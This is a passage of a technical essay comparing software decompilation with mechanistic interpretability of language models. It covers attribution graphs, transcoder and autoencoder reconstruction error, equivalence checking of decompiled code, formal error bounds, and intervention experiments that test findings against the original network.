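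The second example is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model answers B from the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces this answer to a feature that responds to tokens after "(b)" and to features that promote saying "B". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. When Ameisen and colleagues investigated further, they found three features that seemed to be active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They suspect that the features direct attention to the right option, but say this explanation involves a lot of conjecture.

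Both graphs could get high replacement and completeness scores, because neither score covers the choice of where to attend. The scoring prompts may also leave out such cases. Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts whose next token had not appeared earlier in the text, which excludes simple copying like the Aunt Sally example.

Explaining attention is harder than explaining MLP outputs because each attention value depends on pairs of features, one from each position. With 100 active features at each position, a single attention head has 10,000 pairs. Researchers have begun to address this problem. Hanna and colleagues cite work by Kamath and colleagues (2025) that adds sparse autoencoders to trace how features direct attention. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring features, has since added two tools from the research group OpenMOSS. One, Lorsa, replaces attention modules with a sparse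 approximation, and the other traces where attention patterns come from.

The graph also omits inactive features without marking the gap. A model may give a false answer because something suppressed the features that normally produce an "I don't know" response. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about a famous person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin. Someone who didn't already suspect suppression would have to search tens of millions of inactive features to find them.

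A reconstruction also doesn't show when a feature has been labeled incorrectly. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded only when the two numbers being added ended in 6 and 9. They were able to correct the mistake because they could test the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. Researchers can't test every case for a feature that seems to represent, say, harmful requests.

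### Is the residue noise?

Evidence suggests that reconstruction errors are not random noise, although most of it comes from sparse autoencoders rather than transcoders. If the errors were random, researchers could reasonably ignore small ones.

Gurnee (2024) replaced a network's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much the network's predictions got worse. The reconstructions did more damage than random changes of the same size, which suggested that their errors were unusually harmful. But two follow-up studies from the same year, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, found that the difference disappeared when they compared the errors with changes in the direction from one real activation to another, instead of in a completely random direction.

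The choice of comparison matters because a random change may fall mostly in directions that later layers barely use, while the difference between two real activations may lie almost entirely in directions they do use. Together, these studies suggest that autoencoder errors do about as much damage as ordinary changes in what the network represents. This is less alarming than Gurnee's result alone, but an error can still matter much more than random noise of the same size.

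In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether an autoencoder's errors can be predicted from the original activations. They took about 247,000 activations from each of several Gemma and Llama models, fitted a linear formula on part of this data, and tested it on the rest. The formula explained 15–72% of the variance in the error itself. A similar formula explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's size.

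Noise unrelated to the activation would have given a figure near zero, so the result implies that autoencoders consistently miss certain directions. Engels and colleagues found that most of the effect did not come from autoencoders making features too weak, which would also leave a predictable error.

Larger autoencoders mostly did badly on the same tokens as a small one. Researchers could therefore use a small autoencoder to estimate which parts of a text would remain hard to explain before training a bigger one.

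Engels and colleagues then split the error into the part their linear formula predicted and the part it didn't, and trained a new autoencoder on each. The one trained on the unpredicted part fitted its data less well and produced less interpretable features, so this part probably contains fewer simple features that a larger autoencoder could learn. The unpredicted part still affected the network, since both parts raised the cross-entropy loss in proportion to their size.

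In the middle layers, the unpredicted part stayed roughly constant as autoencoders grew, if the number of active features was fixed. Choosing the active features more carefully reduced it only slightly. Using the outputs of earlier layers' autoencoders reduced it more, which suggests that some of what looks unexplained at one layer has a simpler description elsewhere in the network.

Nobody has shown that transcoder errors divide up in the same way. For CLTs, Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features. Their CLT with 32,768 features per layer left 27% of the variance unexplained, so reaching 13.5% would take about 2.5 million features per layer. They measured the trend only between 8,192 and 32,768 features per layer. If transcoder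 error has a constant component like the one in autoencoder error, even 2.5 million might not be enough.

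## Can equivalence be proved instead of tested?

Researchers can now prove that many short decompiled functions match a reference version, and the proof usually takes no more than a second. Proofs about neural networks cover only tiny models, single layers, and a small circuit that a researcher rebuilt to make a proof possible. No one seems to have proved a useful bound for a full replacement model.

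### Proving each translation

Proving that a compiler always translates correctly is hard because compilers are large programs and every new release needs a new proof. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed proving each translation correct instead. After every run of the compiler, a separate program tries to prove that the resulting machine code correctly implements the source.

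Proving equivalence requires a single mathematical framework that can describe both programs, and a definition of correct implementation. Pnueli and colleagues used refinement, meaning that the translation may do only what the source program allows. Refinement is looser than equality because languages such as C leave some behaviour undefined, and the compiler can then choose what happens.

The proof concerns only the two programs, so it doesn't matter how the translator works. In *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, Necula (2000) applied the idea to the GNU C compiler. His system compares the program's intermediate form before and after each compiler pass. It uses a few heuristics to infer what changed, without help from the optimiser. The same approach suits learned decompilers, whose changes also have to be inferred.

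Loops are the main difficulty, because a loop can run any number of times. Alive2, a tool that checks optimisations in LLVM, unrolls each loop into a fixed number of copies of its body and compares the two programs only up to that number. The second line below is an invented faulty translation of the first:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n && i < 8; i++) a[i] = 0;
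```

A checker limited to four iterations would find no difference between them, because they first behave differently when `n` is 9. A translation that passes may therefore still be wrong, although according to *Faultless*, Alive2 can detect many interesting errors in LLVM. Alive2 also doesn't allow programs to convert integers to pointers, which decompiled code does very often.

### Checking a learned decompiler against a rule-based one

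*Faultless* presents a tool of the same name that applies translation validation to learned decompilers. The tool compares a learned decompiler's version of a function with a rule-based decompiler's version, which is more likely to be correct. Neither version has to compile, which is useful because an analyst often looks at one function from a large binary and doesn't have definitions for the functions it calls.

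Faultless counts two functions as equivalent if, for the same inputs:

- they return the same value, and any memory that the returned value points to has the same contents;
- the memory that each argument points to has the same contents when the functions finish;
- every call in one function has a counterpart in the other, with the same arguments and under the same conditions;
- global variables end up with the same values;
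- the names of called functions and global variables correspond one to one.

Faultless ignores the order of calls, so it counts a function that prints "a" and then "b" as equivalent to one that prints "b" and then "a". It can't analyze the code inside the called functions. If it required the same order, it would have to assume that every call might affect every other, and it would reject many correct versions. It can also ignore common quirks of rule-based decompilers, such as returning a leftover value from a function that should return nothing.

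One example from the paper is a function that looks up an item in a hash table. The first version below comes from a rule-based decompiler, and the second from OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

```c
v3 = func4(a1, a2);
if (v3 == -1)
    result = 0LL;
else
    result = func1(*(_QWORD *)(a1 + 8), v3);
return result;
```

```c
index = hash_table_find_index(table, key);
if (index == -1)
    return 0;
return table->entries[index];
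```

The comparison works as follows:

1. Faultless translates both versions into the same intermediate language and gives them the same symbols as arguments.
2. It runs both on those symbols. Where two paths through a function meet again, it merges them into one formula, which avoids the explosion of paths that slows down other kinds of symbolic execution.
3. It looks for matching calls. `func4` and `hash_table_find_index` receive the same arguments under the same conditions, so Faultless treats their unknown results as equal.
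4. It uses that match to compare whatever depends on it. The rule-based version calls `func1` when the result isn't −1, but GPT-5.5's version has no such call, so the proof fails.

Faultless reported the missing call, and GPT-5.5 added it. Omitting the call was a real mistake because the function does more than read an array entry.

Faultless handles loops by induction instead of unrolling them. It runs the loop body once, with a symbol $\varphi$ for the value of `i` at the start of an arbitrary iteration. It then tries to prove that both versions start with the same `i`, that if `i` matches before an iteration, it also matches after, and that both versions continue under the same condition. If all three hold, the loops match for any number of iterations. In the array example, both versions start at 0 and go from $\varphi$ to $\varphi + 1$, but one continues if $\varphi < n$ and the other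 only if $\varphi$ is also less than 8, so the proof correctly fails.

This method needs each loop in one version to correspond to a loop in the other. Compilers sometimes restructure loops, and a learned decompiler that correctly restores the original loop then fails the check. Asking GPT-5.5 to keep the rule-based version's loops raised its pass rate on optimised code from about 73% to 78%.

### How often the proof succeeds

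Faultless's developers tested how many correct versions it can recognise by comparing original source functions with the output of Hex-Rays, which should be equivalent. Faultless proved 51% of 1,565 pairs equivalent for unoptimised code and 43–45% for optimised code. It crashed on 17–21% of pairs. The test left out about 30% of the functions in the dataset, mostly because they used features that Faultless doesn't support, so Faultless proved equivalence for about 36% of the full set for unoptimised code.

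A second experiment compared functions written by a learned decompiler with their originals in ExeBench, and checked the verdicts against unit tests:

| | Proved equivalent | Not proved | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 525 | 81 | 168 |
| Failed the tests | 6 | 70 | 31 |

One of the six failures in the first column came from a faulty test. The other five mean that about 1% of the proofs were wrong. A failed proof is much less informative, since more than half of the functions that Faultless couldn't prove equivalent passed their tests.

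The wrong proofs come from known gaps in the implementation. The most common gap involves linked lists. If one function sets every entry in a list to 1 and another sets every entry to 0, Faultless can report them as equivalent because it doesn't connect the changes made inside the loop with the list passed to the function.

Another risk is that Faultless by default treats integers as ordinary whole numbers, which never overflow. It switches to fixed-size numbers only if the code manipulates individual bits. The two versions of the buffer check discussed earlier agree on every request in ordinary arithmetic on non-negative numbers, so this setting could hide the overflow that made the decompiled version unsafe.

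The rule-based decompiler's output, which Faultless uses as a reference, may also be wrong. The developers examined 30 of the pairs of original code and Hex-Rays output that Faultless had failed to prove equivalent. In four of them, Hex-Rays had changed the function's behaviour, so Faultless was right to reject them. But when an analyst uses the tool, the rule-based version is the only reference, and a learned decompiler that corrects an error in it will fail the check. Faultless could also prove two versions equivalent when both contain the same error, for example if a model kept the −128 that Ghidra had substituted for 128. SymDec avoids this by comparing recompiled code with the binary itself, but it needs code that compiles.

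Feedback from Faultless raised GPT-5.5's pass rate from 74% to 92% on unoptimised code. Some of the improvement came from correcting mistakes, but the model often just copied the rule-based version more closely. For instance, it changed `root->left` back to `*(long *)(a1 + 8)`, which is easier to prove equivalent but harder to read.

Faultless grew out of codealign, an earlier tool that Dramko and colleagues built to compare functions instruction by instruction. In codealign, two instructions match if they perform the same operation on matching inputs under matching conditions. This can show which parts of a function are right. In the function with the impossible test `match > match`, codealign matched the instructions that walk through the list and free memory, but not the comparison. The rule misses equivalent code that is written differently, such as `x + x` and `2 * x`, because the operations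 differ. Codealign proved at most 7% of the unoptimised Hex-Rays pairs equivalent, though its developers designed it to compare a model's output with the original source, not with another decompiler's output.

### A bound instead of equality

Asking how much a replacement model can differ from the original is more useful than asking whether the two are exactly equivalent. Researchers already know that a transcoder differs from the layer it replaces, so they would learn nothing from the counterexample that a solver would find almost immediately.

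A token's logit is the score that the network converts into its probability. Let $\ell_t(x)$ be the original's logit for token $t$ on input $x$, and $\hat{\ell}_t(x)$ the replacement model's. The two models are equivalent within a tolerance $e$ on a set of inputs $D$ if

$$\forall x \in D,\ \forall t: \quad \big|\hat{\ell}_t(x) - \ell_t(x)\big| \le e.$$

This guarantees the same top token wherever the original's top token leads by more than $2e$. In the worst case, the logit of the top token $a$ falls by $e$ while the logit of a rival $t$ rises by $e$, which gives

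$$\hat{\ell}_a - \hat{\ell}_t \;\ge\; (\ell_a - e) - (\ell_t + e) \;=\; (\ell_a - \ell_t) - 2e \;>\; 0.$$

The lead is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so it is easy to calculate from a prediction:

| Original's top two tokens | Lead | Top token is safe if $e$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| 64% and 26% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 41% and 39% | 0.05 | 0.025 |

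With a tolerance of 0.1, the first two predictions are safe, but the third might change.

The condition also limits KL divergence to $2e$ on every input in $D$, because no token's log probability can change by more than $2e$.

The condition is stricter than necessary in one respect. Adding 3 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but breaks the condition for any tolerance below 3. Researchers can avoid this by subtracting the average logit from each model's scores before comparing them. The condition also does not constrain the steps inside the model. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table would satisfy it with $e = 0$ on all 16 of its training inputs.

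### What researchers have proved about networks

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proves minimum accuracies for small transformers trained to find the largest of $K$ numbers. The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input. If each number ranges from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million inputs for $K = 4$ and more than $10^{18}$ for $K = 10$.

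A compact proof uses an explanation of how the model works to cover many inputs at once. If a model mostly attends to the largest number and then copies it, a proof can check those two steps separately instead of checking every combination. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a trade-off between short proofs and tight bounds, because shortening a proof tends to loosen its bound.

The proof therefore also tests the explanation. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was errors with no structure the researchers could describe. A proof has to assume the worst about such errors at each step, and these assumptions compound.

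*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies the method to crosscoders, sparse networks whose features help reconstruct several layers at once. It bounds the error in the final layer by working through the network one layer at a time. To keep the proof short, it takes the feature activations as given and doesn't verify how the encoder calculates them.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) proved something close to the bounded condition for circuits in small image classifiers. They kept the components in the circuit, fixed all the others at constant values, and required the outputs to stay within a given tolerance of the full network's. The set $D$ consisted of small regions around chosen images, each containing infinitely many slightly altered versions of its image. To check a circuit, they combined it with the full network into one larger network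 with a shared input, and used an existing verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs.

They compared these circuits with ones chosen by testing sample images. The next table gives the average circuit size, measured in neurons for the handwritten digits and in image filters for the other three tasks.

| Images | Tested circuits that held throughout the region | Size, tested | Size, proved | Time to find a proved circuit |
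|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 47% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway views | 10% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

For every kind of image, more than half of the tested circuits failed somewhere in the region, although they had matched the network on the samples. Guaranteed circuits were only slightly larger but took far longer to find than the tested ones, which needed less than a second. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

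### A verified circuit for closing quotation marks

The largest language model in this work is about the size of GPT-2, with 144 attention heads. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied whether such a model closes a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. Somani first verified circuits for this task and a similar bracket task in a model with about 8,000 parameters, using 128 inputs per task.

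In the larger model, circuits found by testing repeatedly came close to exact agreement without reaching it. One bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to choose it but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A later quote circuit was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. The only bracket circuit that matched on all 512 prompts used every attention head in the model.

Somani therefore changed the model to make a proof possible. It had already been trained with simpler attention and activation functions than GPT-2's. Somani removed the normalisation steps, which raised the loss by only 0.0087, and replaced selected attention heads with short programs that determine where to attend. After a small adjustment to those heads' outputs, the final circuit had three connections: from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, from that layer to one program head, and from that head to the output.

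A solver confirmed that this circuit chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list. Running the circuit on each prompt would have shown that too. The proof adds that the answer stays the same if every entry of the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01, in any combination. If $m$ is the right mark's lead over the wrong one, and $u$ and $v$ are the vectors that turn the residual stream into their two logits, a change of up to $\epsilon$ in each entry is safe when

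$$m > \epsilon\,\lVert u - v \rVert_1.$$

This resembles the $2e$ rule, but it uses the model's weights instead of assuming that the two logits always move in opposite directions. The least secure of the 1,280 prompts could withstand changes of about 0.015.

The guarantee covers only the inputs on the list. Somani also reports that a solver found a counterexample outside the list, a synthetic input from an earlier set whose inputs had at most three tokens. In a separate experiment, a proposed program for tracking quotation marks agreed with a circuit on all the data used to select it. A solver then found the sequence `! " !`, for which the circuit produced a single quotation mark and the program produced a double one.

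The proof also covers only the rebuilt circuit, not how the unmodified model solves the task. Before the program heads were inserted, switching off the two attention heads Somani had selected still left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct, so the model evidently had another way to close most quotations.

### Why a full replacement model is harder

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved error bounds for individual transcoders and sparse autoencoders in GPT-2. They replaced words in a sentence with synonyms, recorded the activations at each layer, and took the smallest convex region that contained them. A verifier then looked for an upper bound $\delta$ on the difference between any entry of the transcoder's output and the same entry of the MLP layer's output, for all inputs in this region. They also searched for inputs that made the difference as large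 as possible, so the true maximum lies between the largest difference they found and the bound they proved.

For the autoencoder at layer 1, the typical bound was below 1, similar to the change in the network's own activations when synonyms replaced words. The bounds grew in later layers and were generally larger for transcoders. The differences found by searching grew too, so the reconstructions did get worse, and the larger bounds were not only due to the verifier overestimating the error.

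Training an autoencoder at layer 6 to make its error easier to bound reduced the proved maximum by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 when the wording changed. GPT-2 itself may be part of the reason, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases.

These bounds apply to one layer at a time. To combine them, researchers would have to show that every possible output of one block lies within the region that the next block's proof covers. Ladner and Althoff found that their region at layer 6 was about five times too small. Enlarging it would weaken the bound at that layer and might require larger regions in later layers.

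A verifier can also prove too weak a bound if it doesn't track how quantities depend on one another. Suppose a layer outputs $0.5x$ and its transcoder outputs $0.4x$, with $x$ between 0 and 1. The largest possible difference is 0.1. But if the verifier uses only the range of each output, 0 to 0.5 and 0 to 0.4, it can prove only that they differ by at most 0.5. Analysing both networks together, as Hadad and colleagues do, helps to prevent this. Attention makes the dependencies harder to track because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input.

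Even tight bounds for each layer can add up to a useless one for the whole network. If each layer can double an incoming difference and then adds an error of up to $\delta$, the bound after $n$ layers is

$$(2^n - 1)\,\delta.$$

For the 12 layers of GPT-2, this is 4,095 times the error of a single layer. Keeping the final difference below 0.5 would then require $\delta$ to be about 0.0001, thousands of times smaller than the bound of 1 at layer 1. The doubling is an assumption, and real errors often partly cancel, but using that cancellation in a proof would require proving that it happens.

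For some replacement models, the claim to be proved is false. The replacement for the 18-layer model disagreed with the original about the next token on half of the test prompts. On each of those prompts, the claim could hold only if the tolerance were at least half of the original's lead for its top token over the runner-up. A better verifier can't fix that, so researchers would also need more accurate transcoders.

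### Bounding what the reconstruction leaves out

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower kind of guarantee. Researchers would choose one quantity that matters for safety and decide how much error in it they can accept. They would then look for a small set of features that determines this quantity, and prove that everything left out can change it only slightly.

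The idea comes from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to describe large-scale behaviour without tracking every particle. Renormalisation works when small-scale details have only a limited effect on the quantity of interest. Greenspan and colleagues want to find out when the same is true of neural networks.

As an example of such a bound, suppose a model refuses a request whenever a score is above 0. The score depends on 1,000 discarded components, each with a weight of 0.001, and none of them can move by more than 0.1. Even if they all moved in the direction that lowers the score, it would fall by at most $1{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.1 = 0.1$. A score of 0.3 would therefore stay at or above 0.2, and the model would still refuse.

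In a real network, the score depends on the components in a more complicated way, and a discarded component may matter only in combination with others. Greenspan and colleagues propose a research programme and don't yet have a finished method. They think a probabilistic guarantee is a reasonable first goal, and they expect strict separation between important and unimportant components to hold at first only in toy models and under restricted conditions. In larger networks, researchers could test the idea by changing only the discarded components and measuring how much the chosen quantity changes.

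## How are findings checked against the original?

People check a finding by looking for the effect in the original. A security analyst usually runs the binary, and an interpretability researcher changes a feature's contribution inside the network. These checks can expose a false finding even when the reconstruction is poor, but they rarely reveal what the reconstruction left out.

### From suspicion to experiment

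Votipka, Rabin and colleagues asked 16 experienced reverse engineers to repeat a recent job while sharing their screens (*An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, 2019). The analysts worked in three phases. They first got an overview of the program, often by listing its text strings and the system functions it calls. They then scanned selected functions for familiar patterns and formed hypotheses about what the code did. Finally, they tested the hypotheses with small experiments and used the results to decide what to scan next.

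Thirteen of the 16 analysts tested hypotheses by running the program under chosen conditions. Twelve used a debugger, which can pause a running program and show what is in its memory. One analyst had concluded from reading the code that the program would reach a function that looked unsafe only if it was given two input files with a particular string in the first line. She ran the program in a debugger with such files and followed it to that function to check the contents of memory there.

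Another analyst thought a piece of malware used Blowfish, a well-known encryption method. He downloaded an open-source version, compared its structure with the malware's code, and ran both on a file of zeros to see whether the malware's version had been modified. A match on one file would be fairly strong evidence that it hadn't been, because almost any change to an encryption method changes its output, but it would not rule out a change that affects only certain inputs.

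Some findings can be checked without running the program. One analyst suspected that a program could read a variable `x` before anything had written to it. He went through every path in the function that was supposed to set `x` and found that each one either wrote to `x` or returned −1, which made the program exit before the read. He dropped the suspicion because it was wrong.

Analysts also check the decompiler itself. Votipka and colleagues report that five participants recognised situations where decompiled code is often inaccurate and could switch to the disassembly to verify it. One participant did most of his work in Hex-Rays, although friends called this a mistake. He said the decompiler "is only wrong in specific ways", and he blamed it when it showed him an apparently infinite loop that made no sense.

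This habit works for errors that look strange. It is less useful against the JADX error in `setServer`, which looked like ordinary Java, or against a learned decompiler that replaces odd placeholders with sensible names. When code reads fluently, analysts have to decide which details matter enough to check, because the code's appearance won't alert them to errors.

### When nobody runs the program

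Running a binary can be difficult. One participant in the same study read the software from a cheap camera instead of running it, because setting up an emulator would have taken too long. Nine of the 16 participants sometimes worked through code line by line in their heads, but Votipka and colleagues never saw anyone do this for more than 50 lines.

A newer experiment gives some idea of how often errors remain when people can only read the code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 experts and 24 novices two programs each to analyse in IDA Pro. Participants had help from a language model on one of the two, chosen at random, and could not use a debugger on either. Of the 96 written solutions, 20 made at least one false claim about the program, ten with the language model's help and ten without it.

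Three participants reported buffer overflows that did not exist, each in a different function and each suggested by the language model. They spent more than three times as long as average on those functions, but the extra reading did not correct the mistake. Trying to trigger the overflow might have corrected it, but no group in the study could run the programs, so the study can't show how many of the 20 errors testing would have caught.

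### Giving a model both the source and the binary

AI models now follow much the same routine. In 2026, Anthropic described how its model Claude Mythos Preview looks for vulnerabilities in closed-source software. The model first reconstructs plausible source code from a stripped binary. Anthropic then gives it both the reconstruction and the binary, and asks it to find vulnerabilities in the reconstructed source and validate them against the binary where appropriate. Anthropic runs the model many times on each project.

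Anthropic reports that this approach found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. It withheld the details because none of the flaws had been fixed when it published the account. It does not say how many suspected flaws were ruled out by checking them against the binary, which would have shown how much the reconstructions misled the model.

According to the same account, memory errors are easier to confirm than logic flaws. In its work on open-source programs, Anthropic used AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory. These crashes are unmistakable, and Anthropic had not yet found a false positive among the memory errors it confirmed this way. A logic flaw, such as a login check that someone can bypass, doesn't cause a crash, so somebody has to judge whether the program was supposed to behave that way. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't validate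 these findings nearly as well.

### Replacing Texas with California

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so any conclusion drawn from it about the original network is a hypothesis. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the hypothesis becomes a finding only when researchers test it with an intervention. The intervention changes features that belong to the transcoder, but the effect appears in the original network's output.

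Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested a graph for a prompt that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin": "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph showed two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut that skipped the state. The test went as follows:

1. They grouped related features under labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They settled the groups and labels before measuring any effects.
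2. They read a prediction off the graph. Suppressing "Dallas" should weaken "Texas" and "say Austin" but leave "say a capital" mostly unchanged.
3. They ran Haiku on the prompt, changed what the "Dallas" features contributed to the MLP outputs, and let the later layers run on the result.
4. They measured how active the other groups now were and looked at Haiku's answer.

The prediction held, and Haiku named other state capitals instead of Austin. Suppressing "capital" had the opposite effects, weakening "say a capital" and leaving "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku complete the sentence with something that was not a capital.

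They then built a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Ameisen and colleagues explain how the third step works. Suppose feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and a researcher multiplies it by $M$. The MLP output at layer $\ell$ then changes from $y^{\ell}$ to

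$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M - 1)\, a_s\, W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},$$

where the last term is the feature's decoder vector for that layer. Setting $M$ to 0 removes the feature's contribution, and setting it to −1 reverses it. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature writes to many layers, so the researcher also chooses an intervention layer. Up to that layer, the MLP outputs stay fixed at their altered values. After it, the original MLP layers respond to the change. Attention patterns stay as they were in the undisturbed run.

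### Effects that the method guarantees

Part of the agreement in such a test is automatic. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another depends on the same fixed weights in both the experiment and the graph. The experiment must therefore reproduce the graph's direct effect if the second feature reads from a layer at or before the intervention layer.

Effects later in the chain are more informative than the first one. Suppose a graph shows that A activates B, B activates C, and C makes a word more likely. When researchers suppress A, B falls almost automatically. Whether C also falls and the word becomes less likely depends on the original network. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence. In the Dallas experiment, the switch to "Sacramento" is stronger evidence than the drop in "Texas" features.

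### How well do graphs predict the effects?

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the influence scores in their graphs matched the effects of removing features in their 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph in turn and recorded how much each later feature's activation changed. The average Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence scores was 0.72. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

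This is a good result for choosing which connections to investigate, but it doesn't mean that 72% of the connections are real. The comparison ignores whether an effect was positive or negative. It also includes direct effects, which probably raise the score because the method nearly guarantees them.

A second test compared whole models. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared how the two models' internal activations shifted at each later layer. One layer after the change, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These two figures fit together. If two shifts $u$ and $v$ have the same length, then

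$$\frac{\lVert u - v \rVert^2}{\lVert u \rVert^2} = 2 - 2\cos\theta = 2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4.$$

The angle between them is about 37 degrees, so even one layer later, the replacement model gets only the general direction right. The similarity at this point ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8 across layers and kinds of change.

After an intervention, the original and the local replacement model diverge more in later layers. The replacement model's error in the direction of the shift grows gradually, but its error in size can be large, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. In an invented example, a network divides its residual stream by the stream's length. The stream is (3, 4), with length 5, and an intervention doubles it to (6, 8). The original now divides by 10 and gets (0.6, 0.8), the same as before the intervention. The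 local replacement model still divides by the frozen value of 5 and gets (1.2, 1.6), so it shows a large effect where the original has none.

Transcoders trained separately for each layer did about as well on direction. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest transcoders, errors built up slightly faster after several layers.

These numbers look worse than the results of the successful case studies, but those studies tested much coarser claims. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of features at once, checked only whether other groups rose or fell, and reported results from the intervention layer with the largest effect. The graphs make far more precise predictions. In a study of how Haiku adds 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model were now adding 9 and 9 in the ones column. By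 the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

### Forcing the answer

An intervention on the network can also succeed because it is large. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values before the output changed noticeably. In one example, reversing a feature that promotes an "A" in an acronym had only a minor effect, but multiplying it by −5, which subtracts six times its normal contribution, had a clear one.

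The next table uses invented numbers to show why this matters. A "California" feature at its normal strength adds 0.2 to the logit for "Sacramento".

| Strength of the feature | Logit for "Austin" | Logit for "Sacramento" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 5.0 | 2.0 | Austin |
| Normal | 5.0 | 2.2 | Austin |
| 20 times normal | 5.0 | 6.0 | Sacramento |

In ordinary use, this feature contributes very little, and the network could rely mostly on something else to name the capital of California. The last row therefore doesn't prove that the network uses the feature for this.

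Ameisen and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for the large strengths. They think each experiment captures only part of a mechanism, since several similar features often contribute to the same function. If researchers change only some of these features, they may have to change them more strongly to make up for the rest. Both explanations predict that small changes will fail and large ones will work, so a successful large change isn't evidence for one over the other.

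Comparison with other features can rule out the simplest version of the problem, in which any large push would produce the same result. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran the state capitals test on Gemma 2 2B for all 2,450 ordered pairs of different states. They suppressed the features for one state and amplified those for the other, using a default factor of 20. If that failed, they searched for a strength that worked. They let attention respond to the change, which makes a success harder to attribute to the frozen setup.

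The answer switched to the intended capital for 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features matched for number and layer and given the same search. In a smaller test with Texas as the target, labelled features worked for 40 of 49 states. Features chosen only for their high influence in the graph worked for at most six, even when their combined influence was greater.

The effect therefore depends on which features researchers push. But the comparison doesn't rule out the case in the table, because the invented feature does promote "Sacramento" and a random one wouldn't. Birardi and Paulo also counted a pair as a success if any of several combinations of features worked, and some combinations directly promoted the name of the capital. Successes from those combinations are better evidence for the labels than for a two-step account of how the network finds the answer. On other subjects,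 the method switched the answer for 77.8% of pairs about book authors, 41.7% about company founders and 18.9% about painters.

Analysts face the same difficulty when they force a program into a particular state. Five of the 16 in the study by Votipka and colleagues sometimes altered the binary to make it follow a chosen path. One changed a piece of malware so that its check for a debugger never detected one. Forcing a branch shows what the code there does, but not that any real input leads to it. An input that triggers the behaviour in the unaltered binary is better evidence. For a network, the nearest equivalent is to keep the change within the range of values the feature takes on ordinary prompts and check whether the effect is as large as the graph implies.

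An intervention can also seem to succeed because the person judging it hopes it will. To reduce this risk in ten experiments on image generators, Mazur and colleagues asked annotators a fixed question about pairs of images without telling them which image came from the altered run. They also chose which graphs to pursue before they knew whether the interventions would work. In one comparison with equal numbers of changes, changing features chosen from the graph corrected an object's default colour more often than changing the colour feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time. The altered run used a slightly different network from the original, since a transcoder computed each layer that contained a changed feature.

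A successful test also supports an explanation only for the kind of change that researchers tried. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes this limit explicit by stating in advance how the changes are sampled. An explanation that holds when each part of the network's state has a 10% chance of being swapped may fail when the chance is 50%.

### False findings and missing ones

Checking against the original improves the findings that someone already has. Suppose a program contains ten flaws, and its decompiled code shows eight of them plus four that the original doesn't have. If an analyst checks all twelve without making a mistake, the result is:

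| | Before checking | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Reported flaws | 12 | 8 |
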